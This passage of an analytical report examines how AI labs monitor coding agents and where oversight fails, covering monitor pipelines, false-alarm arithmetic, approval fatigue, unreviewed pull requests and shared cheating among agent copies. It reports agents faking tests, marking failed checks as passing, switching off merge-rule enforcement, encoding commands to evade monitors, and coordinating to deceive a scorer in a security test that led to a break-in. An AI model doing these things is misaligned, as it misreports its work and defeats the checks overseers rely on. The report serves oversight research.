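A monitor can read only what the company records. OpenAI's monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's commands, their output and its reasoning. The 0.1 percent of trajectories it didn't read came mainly from custom or local setups. If there were 30 million trajectories in total, up to 30,000 went unread. These weren't a random sample, since work on an unusual setup is probably unusual in other ways.

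A high figure may also describe only part of a company's activity. The 99.9 percent referred to coding agents, and the security tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July ran without this kind of monitoring. Records can be incomplete too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10 percent of the agents' activity in that attack was missing from the transcripts because their working environments had reset or their runs had ended early.

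Reading everything with the most capable model is expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and save the strong ones for riskier work. In March, OpenAI instead used its most powerful model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor nearly everything. The system it described in August has more stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, using more computing power at each step.

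Some pipelines have another automated stage between the monitor and the human reviewers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where this stage filters, ranks and summarizes the monitor's output. A small team then reviews tens of cases a week and can escalate them.

When OpenAI's August system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

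A faked test would probably not trigger an urgent alert, because the investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Disabling a check might count as the last of these, but a program with hard-coded answers would be minor by comparison, and the system might not flag it.

### What OpenAI's monitor found

By March, OpenAI's monitor had caught agents encoding commands so other monitors would not recognise them, calling copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage, sandbagging or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal. Its staff mostly saw agents fixate on completing the task, or on seeming to complete it, which is also the usual motive for familiar cheating.

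*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, calculates from OpenAI's figures that the system escalated only 0.001 to 0.01 percent of trajectories for human review. With 30 million trajectories over five months, that would be 300 to 3,000 cases, or two to 20 a day, which a small team could read.

Those numbers can't be a count of familiar cheating. At the rate of severe monitor evasion that Transluce found in SWE-chat, 30 million sessions would contain 570,000 cases. A gap of at least 190 times is hard to explain even if OpenAI's engineers work very differently from the developers in SWE-chat and a trajectory isn't the same unit as a session. More likely, OpenAI's threshold for escalation was much higher, and most ordinary cheating either stayed below it or went unnoticed.

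Some cases that reach a human reviewer are hard to interpret. An automated loop had asked one agent "What is the time" hundreds of times. The agent began to reply with its own instructions, including an order to delete the other side's login keys without asking. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion rather than a serious attempt at manipulation, but the agent might also have been trying to make the questions stop. A reviewer has to choose an interpretation before deciding what to do.

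### A million runs a day

OpenAI has not published its monitor's false positive rate, so this example uses invented numbers to show the effect of false alarms. Agents do a million runs a day, and a monitor reads them all. It catches 80 percent of the runs that involve cheating and wrongly flags 1 percent of those that don't.

| Runs that contain cheating | True flags | False flags | Missed cheats | Precision |
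|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 2,000 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 200 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 20 | 0.8% |

If p is the prevalence, the precision in the last column is:

p × recall ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

If agents cheat one-hundredth as often, the number of missed cheats falls from 2,000 to 20. But the number of flags to review falls only from 17,900 to 10,079, because nearly all the remaining flags come from honest runs. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take 210 people working eight hours a day. Each would find a real case only about once every two and a half working days, so they would probably become less attentive.

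Real monitors can be much more selective than this one. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flags one or two in every thousand, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Even if all those flags were wrong, the false positive rate could not be much above 0.2 percent. With a rate of 0.1 percent and the same recall, the bottom row of the table would have 1,000 false flags instead of 9,999, and its precision would rise to 7.4 percent. That would still mean more than 12 false alarms for each real case caught. A monitor may also flag few transcripts because its threshold is high, in which case it will miss more real cases.

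### Adding a second reader

The usual remedy is to have a stronger model reread the flagged runs. If that model keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones, then at a prevalence of 0.01 percent it passes on 72 real cases and 500 false alarms. About one in eight of the remaining flags is real, and checking them all would take 12 people rather than 210. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the reviewers would receive 7,200 real cases and 495 false alarms, so about 94 percent of the flags would be real.

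The second reader also discards some real cases, and its misses combine with those of the first:

overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 × recall of stage 3

Two successive stages with recalls of 80 and 90 percent have an overall recall of 72 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, adding the second stage raises the number of missed cheats from 2,000 to 2,800. If a human reviewer then recognises 90 percent of the real cases in the queue, overall recall drops to 65 percent, so more than a third of the cheats go undetected even though no stage misses more than a fifth of those that reach it.

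This multiplication is right only if someone has measured each stage on the cases that the previous stage passed on, and the same is true of false alarms. A model that wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary honest runs may do much worse on honest runs that have already misled another model. Deshpande and colleagues found that leading models tend to reach the same verdicts. If the second model shared the first one's mistakes and passed on half of its false flags, people would receive about 5,000 false alarms a day along with their 72 real cases.

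Later stages never see a run that the first one doesn't flag, which is a reason to set the first threshold low. Suppose the first monitor catches 95 percent of cheats and flags 5 percent of honest runs. At a prevalence of 0.01 percent, the second reader reads about 50,000 runs a day instead of 10,000, and passes on about 86 real cases and 2,500 false alarms. That is 13 or 14 more cheats a day than before, but reviewers spend about 25 extra hours reading for each one. This might be worthwhile for attempts to steal data, but hardly for hard-coded answers in a minor tool.

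### How many test cases reach a person

Nobody knows how many real cases a monitor misses, so companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about such tests and concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's monitoring worked.

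Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged the test transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person. The difference could be large. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 test cases, the filters keep 60 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 80 percent of what they receive. The published figure would be 90, although people would correctly identify only about 43 cases.

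Anthropic may not know the later figures. Charnock and colleagues report that the company has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and that it sometimes changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported, along with others that they had not. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The objection is strong because employees may report an agent that deletes their files but overlook one that quietly weakens a test. Treating their reports as a second, independent search would still give the monitor an estimated recall of 100 percent, without showing whether it catches weakened tests.

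GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of test cases that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, the time between an attack and its detection, and coverage figures for each type of deployment. These figures are informative only if the test cases resemble real attacks, which is easier to achieve for familiar cheating than for sabotage. Researchers have already collected thousands of real transcripts in which agents game tests, so a company could run some of them through its pipeline now.

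Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in live agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto luggage screeners' X-ray displays. This method probably overstates recall, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Independent checks also help. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses when it tested part of Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

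### What an agent does in half an hour

An agent that takes ten actions a minute takes 300 in half an hour, and a thousand such agents take 300,000. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and at the same pace they would take nine million actions in half an hour. Most of these actions would be harmless. If ten agents in a thousand were misbehaving, they would take 3,000 of the 300,000 actions. If all thousand had the same fault, it could affect any of the 300,000.

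The delay also depends on when the half hour begins. In March, OpenAI said that serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the monitor reads a conversation after it has finished. If so, when an agent works for six hours without a break, a cheat at the end of the first hour could wait five and a half hours, or 3,300 actions, for human review. In August, OpenAI set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If people took another 30 minutes to review the flag, an agent could take 600 actions before anyone paused it, even if everything went to plan.

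Agents are not always stopped soon after a monitor flags them. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a way to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so an instant alarm would have shortened the episode by less than a tenth.

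Other delays have been far longer. Anthropic's human reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. When no monitor reads the activity, the delay may last until somebody thinks to look. Models in Anthropic's security tests broke into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April 2026. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, this went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

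Delay also depends on the length of the queue. Anthropic's staff review about 50 trajectories a week. If 60 a week needed review, the backlog would grow by ten each week, and after a year a new case would wait more than ten weeks. Pistillo and colleagues consider a sudden incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at the normal pace, though they concede that people could work faster in an emergency. If the flags all came from one familiar trick, such as the same edit to the same test file, reviewers could confirm 20 cases and then write a rule that reverses the rest.

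### Harm that someone can undo

How much a delay matters depends on what the agent did. If it rewrote a test file, someone can restore the old version from the project's history a week later and rerun the tests. But if it sent a customer's records to a public website, deleting the copy a minute later may not help, because somebody could already have downloaded it. Reading transcripts afterwards is therefore a reasonable safeguard against rewritten tests, but preventing a leak requires either a check that runs before the action or an agent that has no access to the records.

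Most familiar cheating is reversible at first but becomes harder to reverse over time. For example, an agent might fake a test in a shared program to which other agents make 20 changes a day, two of which rely on the faulty part. After half an hour, there is probably nothing else to check. After a week, there are 14 dependent changes, and other work may rely on those. If the program has gone to customers by then, some of the harm may be permanent. Reviewers therefore need to catch the fake before the next merge or release.

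Training has a similar deadline, because rewarding an agent for cheating makes it more likely to use the same trick again. Charnock and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour which nobody reviews can pass into later datasets and into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can go back to an earlier copy of the model only if it knows when the problem began, and it loses all the training since then. In Anthropic's test, its training monitor reliably caught about 90 percent of known reward hacks. Human reviewers see only part of what the company's automated checks flag.

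### Machine reading grows with machine work

Optimists can reasonably argue that monitors can read everything without using too much computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, where inference means running a model rather than training it. If agents do ten times as much work, the monitors need ten times as much computing, but the overhead stays at roughly 20 percent. It might even fall if classifiers that use little computing get better at selecting what the investigators, which use more, should read.

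A company might accept this because human readers could not get through the same output for the same money. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At 20 percent of those amounts, monitoring would cost about $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for someone at the $7,000 mark.

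The 20 percent is OpenAI's own estimate, and it varies considerably between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the monitoring would use computing equal to 10 percent of the total, and extending it to everything would double that. The estimate also doesn't seem to include the work of investigating alarms. METR (2026) spent about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of AI models) on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, had planned two days at OpenAI's offices and stayed for six. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

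The argument about proportional cost does not extend to human review. Anthropic's monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the agents' work grew tenfold and the monitor stayed equally accurate, there would be about a million flags a week, and the same reviewers would see one in 20,000. Anthropic would need ten times as many reviewers to keep the proportion unchanged. To keep the number of false alarms unchanged without hiring anyone, the automated stages would have to mistake honest work for cheating a tenth as often. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation already used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026.

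However, the 50 reviews are less of a concern for familiar cheating, because a program can often check the flag instead of a person. If an agent reports that all tests pass, a program can restore the original tests, run them and compare the results with the report. This settles the matter whether or not the monitor was right, takes little more computing than the test run, and can scale with the agents' work as the monitoring does. People could then review the cases that no program can settle, such as a fixed answer that might have been the agent's honest best guess.

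Automatic follow-up is much less attractive when the system has to stop the agent on suspicion alone. In the example with a million runs and a prevalence of 0.01 percent, pausing every run that the first monitor flagged would interrupt 125 honest runs for each dishonest one. With the second reader, the number falls to seven. A company might well accept that if each pause wasted ten minutes of an agent's time. But if an engineer also had to release each paused run, people would again be the bottleneck, with 500 honest runs a day waiting for them.

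## Human approval, automated approval and unreviewed pull requests

People have two regular chances to stop a cheating agent themselves. They can refuse a command before it runs or reject the finished work when the agent submits it as a pull request. Both depend on somebody paying attention, which gets harder as agents produce more.

### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. After dozens of harmless requests, people tend to click "approve" without reading, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to the company's figures, users accepted 93 percent of requests in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before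 starting work, so they do object when a decision requires thought. Many users had also found ways to avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns them off.

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

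The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may reflect who got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, but a drop is also what one would expect from fatigue.

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's.

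Anthropic is judging its own product, and the comparison may make it look better than it is. The testers worked in somebody else's practice environment, where they would lose nothing if a database was deleted, and a developer protecting real data might read more carefully. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

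### Why the miss rates differ so much

An outside test of auto mode gave a far worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a republished summary of the research, reports that a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios that left it unclear what the agent was allowed to do. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old branches without saying which ones. The agent took 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them through.

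| Cases that auto mode had to stop | Number | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic, March |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic, August |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Anthropic, March |
| Unsafe actions under ambiguous instructions | 142 | 81% | BestHub |

Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, it correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Someone who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. The 128 scenarios all test questions of consent like this one, whereas the testers' commands were meant to be obviously wrong.

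Anthropic's 52 real cases are also few and somewhat selected. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Even ignoring that selection, nine misses out of 52 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

The outside test also counted actions that auto mode never checked. Of the agent's 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which skip the check. Based on the published rates, 51 of those edits were unsafe, making up 44 percent of the misses. The check missed 70 percent of the unsafe actions that reached it. The researchers used Claude Opus, with some human checking, to decide which actions were unsafe, and a stricter standard for that decision would raise the miss rate.

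Later versions of auto mode may miss less misconduct. Apollo Research attacked auto mode by inserting invented misconduct into real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened auto mode. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

False alarm rates also differ. In March, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but about 20 percent of the safe actions in the ambiguous scenarios. It checked actions in two stages. The fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the real overreach. The second stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged, which removed nearly all the false alarms on ordinary actions but raised the miss rate to 17 percent.

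### From dangerous commands to familiar cheating

These studies tested deletions, leaks and similar damage. Very little of auto mode's success applies to the four cheats in the prime-counting task, because it isn't designed to catch most of them.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a recent version of Claude Code, reports that edits inside the project still skip the check. Edited tests and hard-coded answers therefore get through. A false "all tests pass" also gets through, because Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the output of its commands before the check reads the record. Anthropic does this so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve something. This makes sense for deciding whether to allow a deletion, but it removes both the false claim and the evidence against it. Of the four cheats, the check is likely to target only skipping a verification step, and mainly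 where shared systems are at risk.

The result about people probably carries over better. The testers approved commands that were chosen because they looked dangerous. A request to change one line of a test file looks like ordinary work, so I expect tired users to refuse even fewer of those, although Anthropic didn't test this.

Anthropic leaves project edits unchecked because it assumes people can review them later. Auto mode gives reviewers more to check, since its users on company plans submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If anyone catches an edited test, it will therefore be when the agent submits its work.

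### How many pull requests people review

Agents open more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) dates this figure to June 2026 and attributes it to GitHub, citing a news report. The figure may be a little older, since notes to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer on the podcast *AI & I* give 17 million for March. GitHub's chief technology officer has said that 90 million pull requests of all kinds are merged each month, according to basilsworkshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*. Amplifying counts only pull requests that carry an agent's mark, and estimates about 142,000 per weekday between May and October 2026, or a little over four million a month.

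At ten minutes each, 17 million pull requests would take about 2.8 million hours to read, or a month of full-time work for around 18,000 people. That is a small share of the world's programmers. Whether review can keep up depends on how much work reaches each reviewer and whether that person reads it, which can't be judged from the total.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects and found that 84 percent had no recorded human review. No one had reviewed 20,621 of them, and only other AI agents had reviewed a further 7,625.

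A second study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), looks much more reassuring. It draws on the full histories of 2,860 open-source projects. Among projects with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without human review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026.

These figures are compatible because one is a share of pull requests and the other is a share of projects. For example, if one project merges 910 agent pull requests without reading them, and nine others merge ten each and read them all, then 91 percent of the pull requests are unreviewed, but only 10 percent of the projects skip review.

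The studies also cover different work. Duma and colleagues included pull requests that nobody merged, which may have gone unreviewed because nobody wanted them. Their data end in July 2025, before most of the improvement, and 65 percent of their agent pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same agent pull requests and had review records for only 5.4 percent of those from Codex, compared with 51.2 percent of those from GitHub Copilot.

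Agarwal and colleagues report that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, and that this share had fallen to about 12 percent by February 2026. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14 percent.

In projects where both people and agents submit work, Duma and colleagues found that 69.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 69.2 percent of people's had no human review, so reviewers may not have been neglecting agents' work in particular. Much open-source code has always been merged without a second person reading it. There is now more of this code, and one person can add to it faster.

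A recorded review may also be thin. In an average project studied by Agarwal and colleagues, the only person to comment on 40.1 percent of agent pull requests was the one who had submitted them, compared with 21.5 percent of human ones. The developer who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing his own work if the agent is only a tool. For catching familiar cheating, I lean towards treating him as independent, since he didn't fake the test and may not know about it, although he also wants the work finished.

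### Review inside companies

Open-source projects have been reviewing more of their agents' work, but one software company reviewed less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at the company, whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

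The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of such pull requests must have grown roughly ninefold.

The remaining human review became lighter. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. This resembles the sampling calculations, in which a fixed number of human readers cover a smaller share of the work as volume grows.

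AI reviewers filled much of the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19 to 84 percent. But like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer that sees only the proposed change can't tell whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. The extra coverage may not relieve people much either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code. Only 13 percent of the developers used AI to decide which pull requests to look at first, although knowing how agents cheat improves sampling most when it is used to rank work by risk.

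One company can't show what is typical, and this one was unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. It counts a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than the author formally reviewed it. For work without signs of AI, the share of pull requests reviewed stayed at about 80 percent. The share for AI work was typically about eight percentage points lower, though that gap disappears if each contributor gets equal weight. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, the share fell below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in projects that were active throughout. These operators already had less review than others before agents arrived, at about 50 percent.

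### What a review record can prove

All these studies rely on what GitHub stores, which can make review look either rarer or more common than it is.

Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review a change in their conversation with the agent, before a pull request exists. This review leaves no comment on the pull request, so a researcher would count the change as unreviewed. Their example is a vendor's finding that pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3 percent as companies adopted AI. If developers keep moving review into agent conversations, that number could keep rising even if people read every line.

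The opposite error, counting an agent's approval as a person's, is worse for anyone relying on review to catch cheating. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes his own London startup, which required someone other than a change's author to approve it. From 3 October 2026, GitHub recorded all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic updates, as meeting this rule. But 71 of them rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which.

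Agents at the startup also got around the checks. In the days before the rule took full effect, they switched off its enforcement for individual merges. A script used by the agents recorded failed checks as passing. Another agent merged a series of linked changes through unprotected branches in less than a minute. Manji found these cases by checking, for every merge, whether the exact version merged already had an approval and a passing test. A program can repeat that comparison on a schedule and would catch a skipped check, but it can't show whether a person read the code or whether the test was useful.

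### Changes to tests

Among the projects that merge some work without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests with no human review varied widely by type of change. It was 69 percent for test changes, 41 percent for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 percent for bug fixes. For human pull requests, the figures ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects focus their attention where they think the risk is. A bad test doesn't break the product on the day it is merged, so leaving it unreviewed seems safe.

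Saving effort on these pull requests is risky because an agent that weakens a test in one of them would have a good chance of going unnoticed.

The 69 percent figure covers only pull requests whose main purpose is testing. If an agent can't get a bug fix to work and rewrites the test to match the faulty code, it will probably submit both changes together, and the pull request would count as a bug fix. People review bug fixes more often, but they may still miss one altered number among several hundred changed lines.

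Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure how many of the test changes involved tampering, and neither did Duma and colleagues or He and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), in which Claude Code worked through 180 steps of programming tasks and edited test files in 177 of them. An automatic screen flagged 15 for possible tampering. These cases are unconfirmed and didn't come from pull requests, so the result can't be used as a rate of tampering in ordinary work.

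The 177 may matter more, because in everyday programming an agent is supposed to write and update tests. In EvilGenie, the tests came with the problem and the agent had no good reason to touch them, so any edit was a warning sign. Even if all 15 flagged steps had been real tampering, a rule that flagged every change to a test file would have been wrong more than 90 percent of the time. A reviewer has to work out whether the task justified the change, which takes much longer than noticing that a file changed. Test tampering is therefore harder to recognise in a real pull request than you might expect of such a familiar kind of cheating.

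### What happens to the code

If unreviewed agent code were full of faked work, one might expect to see the damage later. The available studies mostly don't find it.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared merge rates for agent pull requests by type of reviewer. Developers merged 45.2 percent of the 281 on which only AI reviewers had commented, and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 on which only people had. Chowdhury and colleagues see this as a reason not to let AI replace human reviewers. The comparison can't show that, because people choose what to review, and a pull request may attract only automatic comments because nobody wants it. A low merge rate could even be good if the AI reviewers were stopping bad work, but there is little sign that they were. In 60 percent of the rejected pull requests with only AI comments, fewer than a third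 of the comments mentioned anything important, judging by keywords.

Kraishan searched the added lines of code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the program, and found them in 2.9 percent of agent pull requests and 4.6 percent of human ones. None of the five agents produced code that needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code over the next 90 days. Developers later reversed 6.1 percent of Codex's merged changes, 11.5 percent of people's and 14.5 percent of those by another agent, Devin. The differences between agents were thus larger than any general difference between agents and people.

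This is good evidence that agent code isn't generally worse, at least in popular projects up to July 2025. But a program that searches for hard-coded passwords won't detect when an agent has hard-coded the answer to a test. The code that prints 4 when the input is 10 has no security weakness, and it needs no follow-up until someone enters a different number, such as 50.

At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. In the week or two after merging AI-written work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible problems.

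### How cheating could grow while reverts stay flat

Merge rates are nearly useless for finding successful cheats. An agent edits a test so that its work will pass, and work that passes gets merged. More cheating could raise the merge rate, but so could lighter review.

Reverts are more informative, since a developer usually undoes a change because something went wrong. But somebody has to notice the fault and trace it to the change. In simplified form:

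revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × chance that someone finds the fault and reverts the change

Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in a year, 40 of them have a serious hidden fault, and people find and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2 percent, and 20 faults remain in the product. The next year developers merge 2,000 changes, 160 of them with such faults, and people find and revert only a quarter of those. The revert rate is still 2 percent, but another 120 faults remain, bringing the total to 140.

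Nobody has shown that this happened at He and colleagues' company, but it is a real possibility because the chance of finding a fault might well fall when fewer people read the code. Familiar cheating can lower that chance further, since the test an agent weakened may be the one that would have exposed the fault. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place, so no revert appears.

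Rare cheating might not show up in revert rates even if people found every case. Kraishan's human revert rate is based on about 3,000 merged pull requests, so it is uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction. If 1 percent of agent pull requests contained a cheat and developers reverted every one, the increase could easily fall within that margin. The flat rates make widespread, quickly discovered cheating unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against undiscovered cheating, such as a hard-coded answer that nobody has tried with an input that would expose it.

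A company could measure test tampering more directly by taking a random sample of merged agent pull requests that changed existing tests, running the old versions of those tests on the new code, and asking someone to explain each failure. Some failures would be legitimate, because the task required the program to behave differently. The company could use the rest to make the first estimate of how much tampering gets merged, without waiting for the product to break.

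## When many agents share one trick

An agent that weakens a test in one pull request may have a thousand copies working on others. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and agents that can exchange messages can share tricks. The calculations so far, however, have mostly treated each agent's cheating as a separate event.

### What sharing does to the numbers

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of finding a certain trick and using it. If they work separately, about ten of them will cheat. The chance that at least one finds the trick is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is above 99.9 percent. If that agent can tell all the others, all 1,000 may use it.

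Copies of an agent can behave alike even if they never communicate. In the extreme case, either all of them find the trick or none does.

| How the agents are related | Chance that any agent cheats | Average number that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Above 99.9% | 10 |
| Identical, so all cheat or none does | 1% | 10 |
| Independent, but all use any discovery | Above 99.9% | Almost 1,000 |

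When agents are similar and don't communicate, the average rate of cheating stays the same, but every agent cheats in one batch out of 100 and none cheat in the other 99. A company could therefore run dozens of clean batches and learn little about the next one. Communication between agents raises the average rate, in this example almost a hundredfold.

Communication also makes very rare tricks matter. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a trick, a trial with 1,000 agents has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. In a run of 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one agent finds it is 86 percent, and if the agents can communicate, one discovery can spread to the rest.

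The best evidence on how real agents behave comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

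Both accounts describe agents having the same idea separately. Two groups set up message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Two agents came up with the idea of a personal mailbox within hours of each other, apparently without contact. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often immediately understood very terse messages, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. These are anecdotes, and a mixed group of models with the same tools and problem might have had the same ideas too.

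Training can spread a trick among agents that never message each other. OpenAI later found a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Every later copy of the model inherits that tendency.

### A security test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a security weakness into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards the model needs. It switches some safeguards off during the test so that the score reflects the model's full ability.

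To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. The instructions allow it to exploit only one specified weakness. Many of the tasks can't be solved that way, though their writers didn't intend this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

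OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95 percent of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and some found they could leave messages there.

In the first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, an agent asked for help with an impossible task. Within an hour, another agent suggested that agents could work out the flag for any task without attacking the target. A third agent later confirmed that this worked, so the group had a general cheat within hours. After three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

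The agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the board's activity over the next day and a half went into ways to deceive one.

### From the scorer to Hugging Face

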